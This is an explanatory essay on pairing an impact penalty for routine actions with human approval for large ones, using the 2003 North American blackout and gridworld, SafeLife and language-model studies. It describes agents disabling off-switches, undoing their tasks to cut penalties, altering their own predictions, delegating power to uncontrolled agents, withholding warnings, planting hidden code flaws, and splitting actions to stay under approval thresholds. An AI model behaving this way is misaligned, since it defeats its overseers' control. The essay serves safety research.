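# Combining an impact penalty for routine actions with human approval for large ones

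## The two controls and the case for stacking them

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to collect as much reward as it can, where the reward is a number its designers have defined for a task. Anything the reward leaves out has no effect on the agent's choices. TurnTrout's *Worrying about the Vase* illustrates this problem with an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. A robot earns reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward depends only on the box. The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change in the world that nobody asked for and that the reward does not reflect.

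Designers can restrain such an agent by changing its objective. They write an impact measure, a formula that scores how much an action changes the world compared with a baseline, such as what would have happened if the agent did nothing. They then multiply this score by a penalty weight, λ, and subtract the result, called the impact penalty, from the agent's task reward. With r for task reward and I for impact, the agent maximizes r − λI, so λ sets how much task reward the agent gives up to avoid one unit of impact.

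Designers can also leave the agent's objective unchanged and require human approval before certain actions. The approver accepts or refuses what the agent proposes. The authorization threshold, τ, determines which actions need approval. It can be a level of impact or a list of action types.

A hybrid design uses both controls, and its rule has three steps:

1. Before acting, the agent scores the action for impact.
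2. If the score is below τ, the agent goes ahead without asking, and the penalty alone governs its choice.
3. If the score is τ or higher, the agent stops, describes the action to the approver and waits for an answer.

The agent has to wait for approval before it takes a large action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a 2026 survey of AI agents, points out that asking only after an irreversible action is "notification rather than control". Approval also has to cancel the impact penalty for that one action. Otherwise the penalty would outweigh the reward for any large action, and the agent would never gain from proposing one.

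### A power grid

Nearly all the actions of a system that keeps a continental power grid from collapsing would be small, such as moving load from one line to another, reconnecting a line after maintenance, or calling for a little more output from a power plant. Very occasionally, the right action would be very large, such as cutting off a city to keep the power on for everyone else. Grid operators call this load shedding.

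The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes an afternoon when operators should have shed load, deliberately cutting power to some customers, but did not. Power lines in northern Ohio sagged into trees and failed, and each failure pushed more current onto the remaining lines. The investigators concluded that shedding 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before a last key line failed at 16:05:57 could have averted the wider blackout. The local utility, FirstEnergy, had no automatic load-shedding scheme, and its operators did not shed load by hand. The blackout reached an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of load, roughly forty times the amount that operators would have had to shed.

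An agent given the same job with a strong impact penalty and no approver would not black out Cleveland, because doing so scores very high on any sensible impact measure. The choice of baseline can make things worse. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) measures impact against a world in which the AI was never successfully switched on. If the grid would have collapsed in that world, saving it is also a large departure from the baseline, so the agent is penalized for the rescue as well as for the blackout. The paper describes a version of this problem in which people ask a low-impact AI to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth, and the low-impact requirement stops it from helping.

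A smaller λ would let the AI do more, but Armstrong and Levinstein think it is unsafe to start with a λ so large that the AI does nothing and lower it until the AI does something useful. Nobody knows how wide the useful range is, or whether it exists. A designer might lower λ in a million small steps while the AI does nothing, and the next step might take the AI straight to dangerous behavior.

Impact penalties also have a problem that goes beyond tuning. In a 2022 Alignment Forum post, *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri examined three leading penalty methods and argued that none can tell good high-impact actions from bad ones. For example, a penalty that stops an agent from wrecking the grid also stops it from rescuing the grid.

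The number of switching actions alone rules out dropping the penalty and having a person approve each one. The task force's report mentions a computer model of the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers the eastern two-thirds of the continental United States and Canada, with 55,000 lines and transformers, more than 40,000 substation connection points and more than 6,000 generators. Control centers exchange real-time data about the system every two to four seconds.

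*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) gives a sense of how many decisions a person could handle. The team, several of whom work for the French grid operator RTE, ran a competition in which AI agents managed a small simulated network, about a third of a standard test grid with 118 connection points. Even on a network that small, an agent had more than 70,000 distinct switching actions available. The organizers modeled the human operator's attention as a budget. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget grew back at 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of three. The winning agent took about 23.5 actions a week, but an operator with that budget could attend to only ten or eleven a week. Asking about every action would therefore have used more than twice the available budget, on a network roughly a thousandth the size of the Eastern Interconnection.

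These figures need some care because the alarms were warnings that the agent had low confidence in its own actions rather than requests for permission, and a formula stood in for the operator. But the formula came from people who know control rooms, and a real operator would have other work besides answering one agent.

During the early afternoon of August 14, a hybrid agent would have shifted load and adjusted generators on its own, with the penalty steering it toward the least disruptive fix. Once only load shedding could help, the score would have passed τ and the agent would have asked an operator whether to drop 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron. FirstEnergy's operators began to think their system might be in jeopardy at 15:42, which would have left about 24 minutes for an answer, though the investigators also wrote that by 15:46 it may already have been too late. After the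 last key line failed, the region broke apart within about six minutes. Marot and colleagues disregarded any alarm raised in the final ten minutes before a blackout, reasoning that a human operator could no longer study the problem. The agent would therefore have to ask while an operator still had time to do so.

### Where the idea comes from

Nobody seems to have invented the hybrid in one go. Its parts come from people working on rather different problems.

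The impact penalty draws heavily on Armstrong and Levinstein's work. They wanted a powerful AI to be safe even with a crude goal such as making paperclips, so that it would make a few more paperclips and otherwise leave the world as it was. Because such an AI might be useless, they also looked for exemptions, reasoning that people cannot list every bad effect in advance but can often say quite exactly which good effect they want. One ingenious exemption uses two AIs to aim a laser that deflects an asteroid. Each AI computes one coordinate of the aim and acts as though the other were switched off. Neither coordinate is enough to deflect the asteroid by itself, so each AI still counts as low-impact. The hybrid in effect uses a much simpler exemption, a person's approval of one specified large action.

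Spielberg and Azaria (2021), in *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety*, start with the burden on the human approver. Their agent breaks a task into subgoals, and having a person check each one would be safest. They consider this unworkable because a household robot that asked permission every 30 seconds while making dinner would save its owner little effort. Instead, the agent scores each subgoal's potential for harm, or criticality, from 0 to 1 and asks only about those above a threshold. For example, washing the dishes gets a low score and putting detergent into the salad gets a high one.

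Spielberg and Azaria argue that the harm score needs to track only *potential* harm, so it can be crude and err toward asking. This is their answer to the objection that judging harm takes the same understanding of human values that the agent lacks. For example, a robot might ask before adding detergent to the laundry because detergent is dangerous in other places. That wastes a moment of someone's time but does no damage.

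The paper sets the threshold from data. Several people look at each action in a sample and vote on whether they would want the agent to ask first. The threshold is then set as high as possible while 95 percent of the "ask me" actions still lie above it. By design, up to one in twenty of the actions people wanted to be asked about will go ahead without the agent asking. The paper describes how one might build the scoring model but leaves building it to later work. It also puts no penalty on subgoals below the threshold, so it supplies only the human-approval half of the hybrid.

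In a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman (2023) raised a different worry. He supposed that AI systems do mostly what people intend, and asked what happens when they outperform people at nearly every job. Companies run by AI would move faster than companies run by humans, and economic pressure would lead people to hand more and more decisions to AI. Schulman proposed building AI that limits its own autonomy by asking for human approval before any consequential action, such as firing someone or making a sufficiently large transaction. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its pros and cons, not just press "OK", so the AI might have to teach them the background and even quiz them to check their understanding.

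Schulman presented this as a preliminary idea with serious flaws. Asking for approval slows everything down, so there would be pressure to drop the requirement. He was more worried that one occupation after another might press regulators to stop AI from doing work it could do well. His example was the New York subway, which he said still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. He also thought the proposal had immediate uses, since an assistant that asks before spending money or handing over a password is harder to trick. Urgent decisions on the grid pose a further difficulty. A lesson and a quiz would suit a decision about closing a power plant next year, but they could use up all the available time when lines are failing every few minutes.

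The closest thing to the full hybrid appeared in the comments under Schimpf and Fluri's post. A reader raised the tension between preventing bad disruption and permitting good disruption. Schimpf replied that a system could start out restrictive and have its restrictions "learned away", or that people could sign off on high-impact actions. He added that signing off seems to require people to understand both what a large action would do and what would happen under a baseline such as inaction. The second requirement is easy to overlook. In Ohio, an operator asked to black out Cleveland would have needed to know what would happen if he refused, and FirstEnergy had not run the analysis needed to find out.

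Since then, work on the two controls has advanced mostly separately. On the approval side, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an "approval gate" for current agents. Fixed rules block some actions and allow low-risk ones, and a person reviews the rest. The gate sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they would do if they were wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a version with five settings, ranging from a prompt for every dangerous action to no gate. The pattern does not penalize the agent for the side effects of actions that pass the gate.

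*RLVP* (2026) reports that penalizing specific, checkable actions during training cut an agent's destructive actions to a sixth of what training on outcomes alone produced. The agent also issued more productive commands than before, so the penalty did not make it passive. This is encouraging for step 2 of the hybrid, although a penalty on actions named in advance is easier to build than a general measure of impact. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses the old problem of choosing the penalty weight λ by adjusting it while the agent runs. People have outlined the full combination, with a penalty below a threshold and human approval above it, more often than they have built it, so most of the evidence about it comes from studies of one half or the other.

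### Scarce attention and shared mistakes

The main argument for the hybrid is that human attention is scarce and best used on large actions. There is wide agreement that it is scarce. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that people cannot approve each action when agents carry out long, complex chains of them, and it recommends matching oversight to risk and reversibility. Asking for approval too often also reduces scrutiny, a problem usually called approval fatigue. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that frequent or rushed requests can lower the quality of review, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to AI assistants, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

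In one scenario in the grid competition, the second-placed agent sent its last alarm more than an hour before the network collapsed. By then it had run down the operator's attention budget, and the blackout came without a usable warning. An agent that keeps its routine effects small and asks for approval only of rare, large actions should leave its approver with some attention left for those actions.

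The main argument against the hybrid is that its two imperfect controls may fail together, because the same impact score sets the penalty and determines whether the agent asks for approval. If a dangerous action scores near zero, the penalty is almost zero and the approver isn't asked. The result is a joint miss, a harmful action that neither control stops. In a household example from Spielberg and Azaria, a robot puts the cat into the fridge without asking because the action scored 0.5, below the threshold of 0.7. A penalty based on that score would have helped only if λ were large enough for the penalty to outweigh whatever the robot gained.

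Asking a person does not guarantee an independent check either. FirstEnergy's control room operators were supposed to catch what the machines missed, but they relied on those machines to monitor the grid. The control room lost its alarm system shortly after 14:14 on the day of the blackout, and nobody there realized it for over an hour.

The controls might also weaken each other. A designer who knows that a person will review the large actions may feel safe setting λ low, which sends more actions over the threshold and tires the approver. An approver who knows that the agent operates under a penalty may read its requests less closely. The case for stacking the two therefore depends on whether the penalty leaves approvers with few enough requests to review them well, and on how often the penalty and the approver fail on the same action.

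## How the impact penalty governs routine actions, and where it fails

Below τ a hybrid agent asks nobody, so the penalty is the only thing keeping its side effects small. Most impact penalties in the research literature share one form, which Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write roughly like this:

reward = r − λ · d(s, s′)

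Here s is the state of the world after the agent acts, s′ is the baseline state, and d is the distance between them. The designer has to choose the baseline, how to measure d, and the weight λ.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain why they use a penalty instead of forbidding irreversible changes. An agent forbidden to do anything irreversible could not make an omelette, because it would have to break eggs. Under a penalty, the reward for the omelette can exceed the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the second or two saved by walking through a vase does not justify the penalty for breaking it.

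### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began work. This works when only the agent changes anything. Otherwise, the agent is also penalized for changes it didn't cause, and it can reduce the penalty by preventing them, which researchers call interference. For example, a grid agent that started work at 3 a.m. would have a reason to stop people from turning on their lights at breakfast.

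The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing from the start. People turn on their lights in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by stopping them. But this baseline can give the agent an incentive to undo what it was rewarded for doing, which is called offsetting. Suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent is penalized at every step after the rescue for the difference. It does best by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

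*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove that incentive. It compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing for that one step, starting from the world as the agent's earlier actions left it. The agent is penalized once for moving the vase and has no reason to put it back.

A one-step comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase *onto* the belt, little has changed by the next step, and by the time the vase breaks, it is broken in the baseline too. Inaction rollouts address this by simulating two futures, one in which the agent takes the action and one in which it does nothing for that step. The agent stays idle afterwards in both, and the penalty depends on how the two futures differ.

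The stepwise baseline also removes some offsetting that people would want. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Wind will knock over a vase indoors unless the agent shuts the door behind it. The agent incurs the penalty for breaking the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door. Lindner and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet found a baseline that stops the agent from undoing its task while still letting it clean up after itself.

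### Scoring the difference

One obvious measure of distance from the baseline state is how hard it would be to return to it. Krakovna and colleagues call this unreachability. Its flaw is that it reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as return is impossible, so breaking a hundred vases incurs the same penalty as breaking one.

They propose relative reachability instead, which counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

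d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every possible state x, and |S| is the number of states. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. In the discounted version, R falls as the number of steps from s to x rises, so the agent also receives a small penalty for making states slower to reach.

A room with two vases has four possible states: both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. When both are whole, the agent can reach all four states. Once it breaks one vase, it can reach only two, so it has lost two of the four and the score is 1/2. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, so it has lost three and the score is 3/4.

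Krakovna and colleagues calculate the relative reachability penalty for breaking one vase. Extending their sum to a room with many vases gives a penalty of 1 − 1/2ᵏ for breaking k of them. The first broken vase adds 1/2, the second adds 1/4, and the tenth adds less than a thousandth. The penalty distinguishes one broken vase from two, but it gives an agent that has already broken nine almost no reason to spare the tenth.

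Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues' 2019 paper, looks at goals instead of states. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which are goals that it does not pursue but keeps track of. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total future reward the agent could collect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then did its best. With ∅ standing for doing nothing,

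impact(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Suppose three auxiliary goals are worth 10, 6 and 4 to an agent that does nothing, and breaking a vase would change those values to 10, 1 and 3. The changes add up to 6 out of a total of 20, so the impact is 0.3. With λ at 0.67, the paper's default, the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.2. If walking around the vase only lowers the third value to 3.5, the penalty for that is less than 0.02. The agent will break the vase only if the shortcut adds more than about 0.18 to its task reward.

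The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues reason that a broken vase gets in the way of every goal that involves vases, probably including the one the designer had in mind, even though nobody wrote it down.

The absolute value bars in the formula mean that the agent is penalized for gains in ability as well as losses. Penalizing gains discourages the agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent that is about to be shut down can achieve almost nothing on any goal, so disabling the switch raises every Q at once. If only losses counted, disabling it would incur no penalty.

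### The gridworld experiments

Researchers first tested these penalties in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. Krakovna and colleagues trained simple learning agents in several gridworlds and scaled the results so that 1 meant the desired behavior and 0 meant the unsafe behavior. They averaged each result over 20 runs.

In the first world, a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck, and a slightly longer route pushes it to the side. The unreachability penalty scored 0 with every baseline. After either push, the agent is on the wrong side of the box and cannot restore the exact original arrangement. Both routes therefore received the maximum penalty, and the agent took the shorter one. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1 with every baseline.

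The second world is a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry person. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it touches the sushi. With no penalty, it mostly left the dish alone and scored 0.8. With a starting-state baseline, it scored 0 under both the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties. They counted the person eating the sushi as an irreversible change, so the agent took the dish off the belt to prevent it. With either inaction baseline, the agent behaved almost perfectly.

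In the third world, the vase on the belt, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. Under the inaction baseline, five of the eight versions of the penalty made the agent put the vase back on the belt, where it broke, and one more sometimes did. Under the stepwise baseline, all eight did well. So in two of the three worlds, a badly chosen penalty was much worse than no penalty.

Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2019 with 30 random auxiliary goals. Their five worlds contained a crate that can get stuck in a corner, a person pacing across the agent's path, an off-switch the agent could disable, a vase on a belt, and a pallet the agent should leave alone as it moves toward a person.

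| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline, with planning | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Same, without planning | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Same, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Same, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
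| Same, charging only for losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The agent that passed every test had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. The version without planning disabled its off-switch because its comparison covered only the next step, which left out most of the difference between staying on and being shut down.

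Krakovna and colleagues also chose the penalty's weight using information that a real designer would lack. For each penalty in each world, they tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that did best on a hidden score of what the designer truly wanted. A designer who had such a score for a power grid could use it as the reward and would not need the penalty.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the penalty in SafeLife, a much larger environment with billions of states. SafeLife is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells live and die according to their neighbors. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain cells, and its side effects are the damage it does to green patterns that the reward ignores. The agent had just one auxiliary goal, which a small neural network generated from observations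 of the agent moving at random.

In the task with the most unpredictable surroundings, the penalized agent earned 111 percent of the ordinary agent's reward and caused 39 percent of its side effects. On another task it cut side effects by only a quarter, and on a third it cut them by 37 percent but earned less reward. A cruder penalty, which counted the cells that differed from the starting state, reduced side effects more than the attainable utility penalty did in some of the tasks where only the agent moved. In tasks where other things moved, the agent with this cruder penalty wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. The experiments support the attainable utility method, but the researchers tested each agent on the same levels it had trained on.

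### Language-model agents

Few researchers have tested impact penalties on agents built from language models. Most recent work either measures such agents' side effects or blocks risky actions from outside the agent. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured the side effects of 11 leading models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The agents took unauthorized actions, such as writing to the wrong record or contacting the wrong person, in 15.2 percent of 2,211 runs. The rate was 38.8 percent on tasks with ambiguous instructions, and it varied almost fivefold between models that completed similar shares of their tasks.

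*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) surveys guards of the second kind, including one that blocks tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse. It also reports experiments in which small agents were trained not to produce certain actions. On tasks with an ambiguous contact, none of the trained versions learned to ask which person the user meant. This is discouraging for any design that relies on the agent knowing when to ask.

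The closest thing to a direct test is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. It keeps the shape of attainable utility preservation but replaces the auxiliary goals with a panel of overseers, which in the experiments were smaller language models. Each overseer scores the proposed action and a safe default action, and the penalty is the sum of the differences. After each step the weight changes by

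λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α)

where ℓ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it did not, α is the harm rate the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η at 0.1 and α at 0.05, a harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. It takes nineteen harmless actions to cancel one harmful one, and this is how the harm rate settles near one in twenty.

In a text adventure that tempts players to behave unethically, an agent with no penalty committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5 percent and earned a reward of 54.0. With a target of 15 percent, violations fell to 12.7 percent with no loss of reward, which was 55.5. With a target of 5 percent, violations fell to 6.2 percent and the reward dropped to 39.5, not far above the 35.0 of an agent that always took the safest option.

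A second test used 300 real software problems and a coding agent secretly instructed to plant a security flaw in about half of its most thorough solutions. Without the penalty, the agent solved 29.0 percent of the problems and delivered flawed code in 55.0 percent of cases. With the penalty set to a target of 5 percent flawed code, it met the target exactly but solved only 14.3 percent of the problems. An agent that always submitted its most minimal attempt solved 12.0 percent, so the penalty removed almost all of the benefit of the stronger solutions.

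This method suits the routine actions in a hybrid system fairly well. It learns from harm that has already happened, which is tolerable for frequent small mistakes, but the paper says it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. Somebody also has to notice and report each harm. Because the overseers judge proposals, the results are better evidence about panels of AI reviewers than about formulas that measure change in the world.

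### Large effects and bad effects

An impact measure scores the size of a change, which can be a poor guide to harm. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. If one reaction gives off 10 kilograms of poison and another gives off 30 kilograms of oxygen for the same output, the penalty favors the first. Changing λ doesn't help, because a high value makes the AI shut the plant down and a low one still penalizes the poison less than the oxygen.

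Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe a more extreme case in which an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would have a trivial impact by comparison.

A designer can fix such cases by choosing auxiliary goals or features that track what people care about. This requires specifying some human values, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Naiff and Goel argue that this is still easier than specifying values in full, because people who disagree about whether an event is good often agree that it is big. To be cautious, a designer can also treat an action as large if anyone would consider it large.

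Playing safe in this way helps with large actions that the formula scores as small, but it does much less for actions that really are small and still do harm. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a follow-up to *Worrying about the Vase*, acknowledges that even a safe impact measure might leave people with unaligned agents that do "small (bad) things instead of big (bad) things". Many of the failures in *Task Success Is Not Enough* are of this sort. One email to the wrong person rules out hardly any future states and barely affects most goals, yet it can expose someone's medical history. In a hybrid, its low score would also keep it from being sent to the approver.

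Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of low-impact AIs might together have a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to what the others do, but describe this as a patch for one problem that doesn't guarantee others won't arise.

### The agent's own predictions

The agent calculates the penalty using its own model of the world, so the penalty omits any effect the agent fails to foresee. Armstrong and Levinstein worry about what happens if the AI later alters the part of itself that makes the predictions. Naiff and Goel think it would have good reason to, since an agent can lower its penalty by coming to believe that its actions change little. They add that even if the agent isn't trying to lower its penalty, learning a better model of physics could lead it to a notion of impact that no longer matches the human one. They found little research on either problem.

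Better prediction can also stop an agent from acting. Moving a chair changes the weather a few weeks later, and an agent that could calculate this would find that everything it does has an enormous impact. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of different futures rather than two exact futures, so that changes nobody could have controlled would mostly cancel out. They knew of no penalty that worked this way.

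Inaction rollouts introduce their own error because they assume the agent will do nothing after its next action. Lindner and colleagues point out that such an agent can consider jumping but can't account for its landing. On a power grid, moving load between lines may take two switching operations, and a rollout in which the agent stops after the first could show customers losing power.

Attainable utility preservation has another loophole because it measures only what the agent itself can achieve. Naiff and Goel relay an argument that an agent penalized for gaining power could build a second agent that it doesn't control and let that agent gain power instead. Persuading a person to act for it might work just as well.

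### Setting the weight

Impact and reward are measured in different units, and the weight λ converts one into the other. If a designer multiplies all task rewards by 50, they must also multiply λ by 50 to keep the agent's behavior the same. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a reward of 50 for finishing a task and Turner and colleagues gave theirs 1, so a weight that worked in one set of experiments does not carry over to the other.

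The 2019 formula divides impact by the total value of the auxiliary goals, which partly sets the scale of λ. In those gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the game, so the agent can achieve nothing further on any auxiliary goal. The scaled impact is then exactly 1, and the agent earns 1 − λ for finishing. If λ is above 1, it never finishes. The useful range was different in SafeLife, where the agent worked well at 0.1, became more cautious at 0.5, and stopped moving at higher settings.

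In 2019, Turner and colleagues were fairly hopeful about starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent did something useful. In the crate world, low values brought the side effects back, but a comfortable range of higher values did not. Lindner and colleagues agree with Armstrong and Levinstein that a single reduction might turn an idle agent into a dangerous one. Gridworlds can't resolve this disagreement, because a designer there can watch an agent fail a thousand times without harm. In a hybrid, a lower λ also sends more requests to the approver.

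### When doing nothing means a blackout

Doing nothing is a safe baseline for a cleaning robot but not for a grid controller, because the grid would fail. Lindner and colleagues make the same point about a self-driving car on a highway, and say that designers must find a safe baseline before they can use impact penalties for any task that needs continuous control.

Suppose an agent could cut customers' power on the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, and its impact is the megawatts of customer load whose supply differs from the baseline. If the agent does nothing, customers lose about 61,800 megawatts. If it cuts off 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron in time, the other 60,300 stay on. Under a stepwise inaction baseline, with rollouts long enough to include the collapse, doing nothing has an impact of zero and making the cut has an impact of 60,300. The 1,500 megawatts that the agent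 cut don't count, because those customers would have lost power anyway.

If the agent earns 603 points for preventing the blackout, it will act only if λ is below 0.01. On a quieter day, the same agent could save a transformer a little wear, worth one point, by cutting off a town that uses 50 megawatts. The penalty would be 50 points with λ at 1, so the agent would leave the town alone. With λ just under 0.01, the penalty falls to half a point and the agent would cut the town off. The point values are invented, but the rescue has about 1,200 times the impact of the town's blackout however the points are set, so a weight low enough to permit the rescue puts only a very small penalty on cutting off the town.

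The designer could instead leave λ at 1 and offer more than 60,300 points for preventing a blackout, but then preventing one would be worth almost any amount of damage.

Shorter rollouts would lower the penalty for the rescue. If the agent looked only a few seconds ahead, the grid would still be running in both futures, and shedding load would score 1,500. But the agent would also miss delayed harm, such as a line that overheats and fails twenty minutes after a bad switching decision.

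The original inaction baseline is worse. If the agent had never acted, the grid would have been dark since the afternoon, so after the rescue the agent is still penalized for every customer who has power. It could lower its penalty by cutting off their power, just as the gridworld agent put its vase back on the belt. When inaction would lead to catastrophe, the agent can also escape a penalty for other damage. Krakovna and colleagues note that if doing nothing means a car crash, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

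Penalizing only losses removes much of the problem, because a running grid leaves more options open than a dark one, so saving it would incur little penalty. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing gains as well can get in the way of desirable change. But in their experiments under the inaction baseline, agents using the loss-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility disabled the off-switch, as did both agents with loss-only penalties in Turner and colleagues' comparison.

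Another option is to replace the "do nothing" baseline with a policy that experts consider safe. For a grid, that might be the standard procedure a competent operator would follow. Shedding load on August 14 would then match the baseline and score close to zero, while failing to shed it would score very high. This is close to ideal for a penalty used on its own. But if a hybrid uses the same score to decide when to ask for human approval, the agent would cut power to Cleveland without asking, because the action's score would fall below the threshold.

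Turner and others have replied that a low-impact agent should not be used to prevent disasters. On this view, saving a continent's power supply is a large impact, and the penalty should discourage it. People would do better to use the agent as a technical adviser that helps them design a different system for the larger job. Critics answer that they wanted impact penalties to stop AI from causing disasters, and that preventing a disaster keeps the world much as it was.

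They also point out that such an agent might not even warn its operators. If it expects them to act on the warning and save the grid, the warning leads to the same enormous departure from the baseline as the rescue would, so the agent scores better by keeping quiet.

A hybrid follows Turner in leaving the large decision to a person. But a request for approval is a warning of this kind, so the agent must not be penalized for what follows from asking. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an exemption that would do this by leaving the AI's message out of the impact calculation and counting only effects that reach the world by other routes. They stress that the exemption does not make the message safe, so the operator has to judge whether to trust the request.

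## Where the threshold sits and how the two layers are joined

Once requests for approval carry no penalty, the designer of a hybrid still has to decide what makes the agent ask, how an operator's answer changes the penalty, and what the agent does when nobody answers. These choices matter a great deal on a power grid, where cutting off a city is usually a disaster but is occasionally needed to prevent a worse one.

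### What triggers a request

A hybrid usually requires human approval when an action's impact score is τ or more. On the grid, τ might be 100 megawatts of customer load. The agent could then reroute power without asking, but it would have to ask before cutting off Akron. The main advantage of a numerical threshold is that it covers actions nobody thought of in advance, but any mistake in the impact formula also affects which actions require approval.

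Engineers could list the types of action that require approval, such as disconnecting customers or shutting down a power plant, without needing a formula. A simple program could check each command against this list, and anyone could read the list to see what is covered. But the list wouldn't distinguish disconnecting a farm from disconnecting a city, and it would leave out any action its writers forgot.

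Designers can also make the agent ask for approval before doing anything it cannot undo. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* bases its approval gate on both irreversibility and the damage a wrong action would do. The designer has to specify whether the trigger applies to the command or to its consequences. Operators can restore power to Cleveland, so the command to shed load is reversible, but someone who depends on a ventilator at home may not survive the outage.

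Another trigger is the agent's uncertainty. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026, including Microsoft's Agent Framework, which lets an agent hand a decision to a person when its confidence falls below a set level. This can catch a low-scoring action that the agent doesn't understand, but not a mistake it is confident about. For example, an agent that depended on FirstEnergy's failed alarms in 2003 would have seen no alerts and had little reason to doubt itself.

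For some coding agents, the approval threshold depends on where they act. OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot can work in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer, and ask for approval only when they need to reach outside it. A grid agent could act freely within one district and ask before touching the lines that connect it to the rest of the grid. This works well as long as effects stay inside the boundary, but on a grid they often spread beyond it.

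A designer can combine several triggers and have the agent ask for approval if any one of them fires. Each extra trigger catches something the others miss but also adds to the number of requests the operator must review.

### One action, one plan or a running total

Suppose τ is 100 megawatts and the agent, trying to protect aging equipment, cuts off 30 neighborhoods of 40 megawatts each in one afternoon. Each cut scores 40, so the agent never asks for approval, and customers who use 1,200 megawatts in total lose power. With λ at 1, the penalty is 40 points per cut, which stops the agent only if each cut earns less than 40. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to avoid the threshold, since it may have run into 30 small problems in a row.

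A running total catches this early. After two cuts the total is 80, and the third would take it to 120, so the agent asks before the third cut. If every approval resets the total to zero, the agent asks again before the sixth cut, the ninth and so on, which makes ten requests in all. Each request should also show the total for the whole day. Otherwise the operator sees ten requests for 120 megawatts each and may not notice that they add up to 1,200.

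Running totals also count harmless disturbances. An agent that makes 500 adjustments a day, each disturbing one megawatt for a moment, would reach the threshold five times a day without doing any harm. The designer could drop anything more than a day old from the total, but then the agent could cut off another 99 megawatts every day without ever asking for approval. If the designer instead subtracted power that the agent restores, the agent could black out 20 districts of 90 megawatts each, restoring each one before cutting off the next, and the net total would never pass 90.

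A running total is also only as good as the scores that go into it. Under relative reachability, the first broken vase in a room scores 1/2 and each later one scores half as much as the one before. With τ at 0.2 and a total that resets after each approval, the agent would ask about the first, second and fifth vases. It would never ask again, however many vases were left, because the remaining scores add up to at most 1/32.

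A third option is to score the whole plan, which avoids a problem with the other two. When moving load takes two switching operations, the first can look like an outage if the agent scores it alone. The agent would then interrupt the operator about a routine job, even though the two operations together have almost no effect on customers. Scoring the whole plan also adds up the small effects of its steps, so a written plan to cut off 30 neighborhoods would score 1,200 and go to the operator at once.

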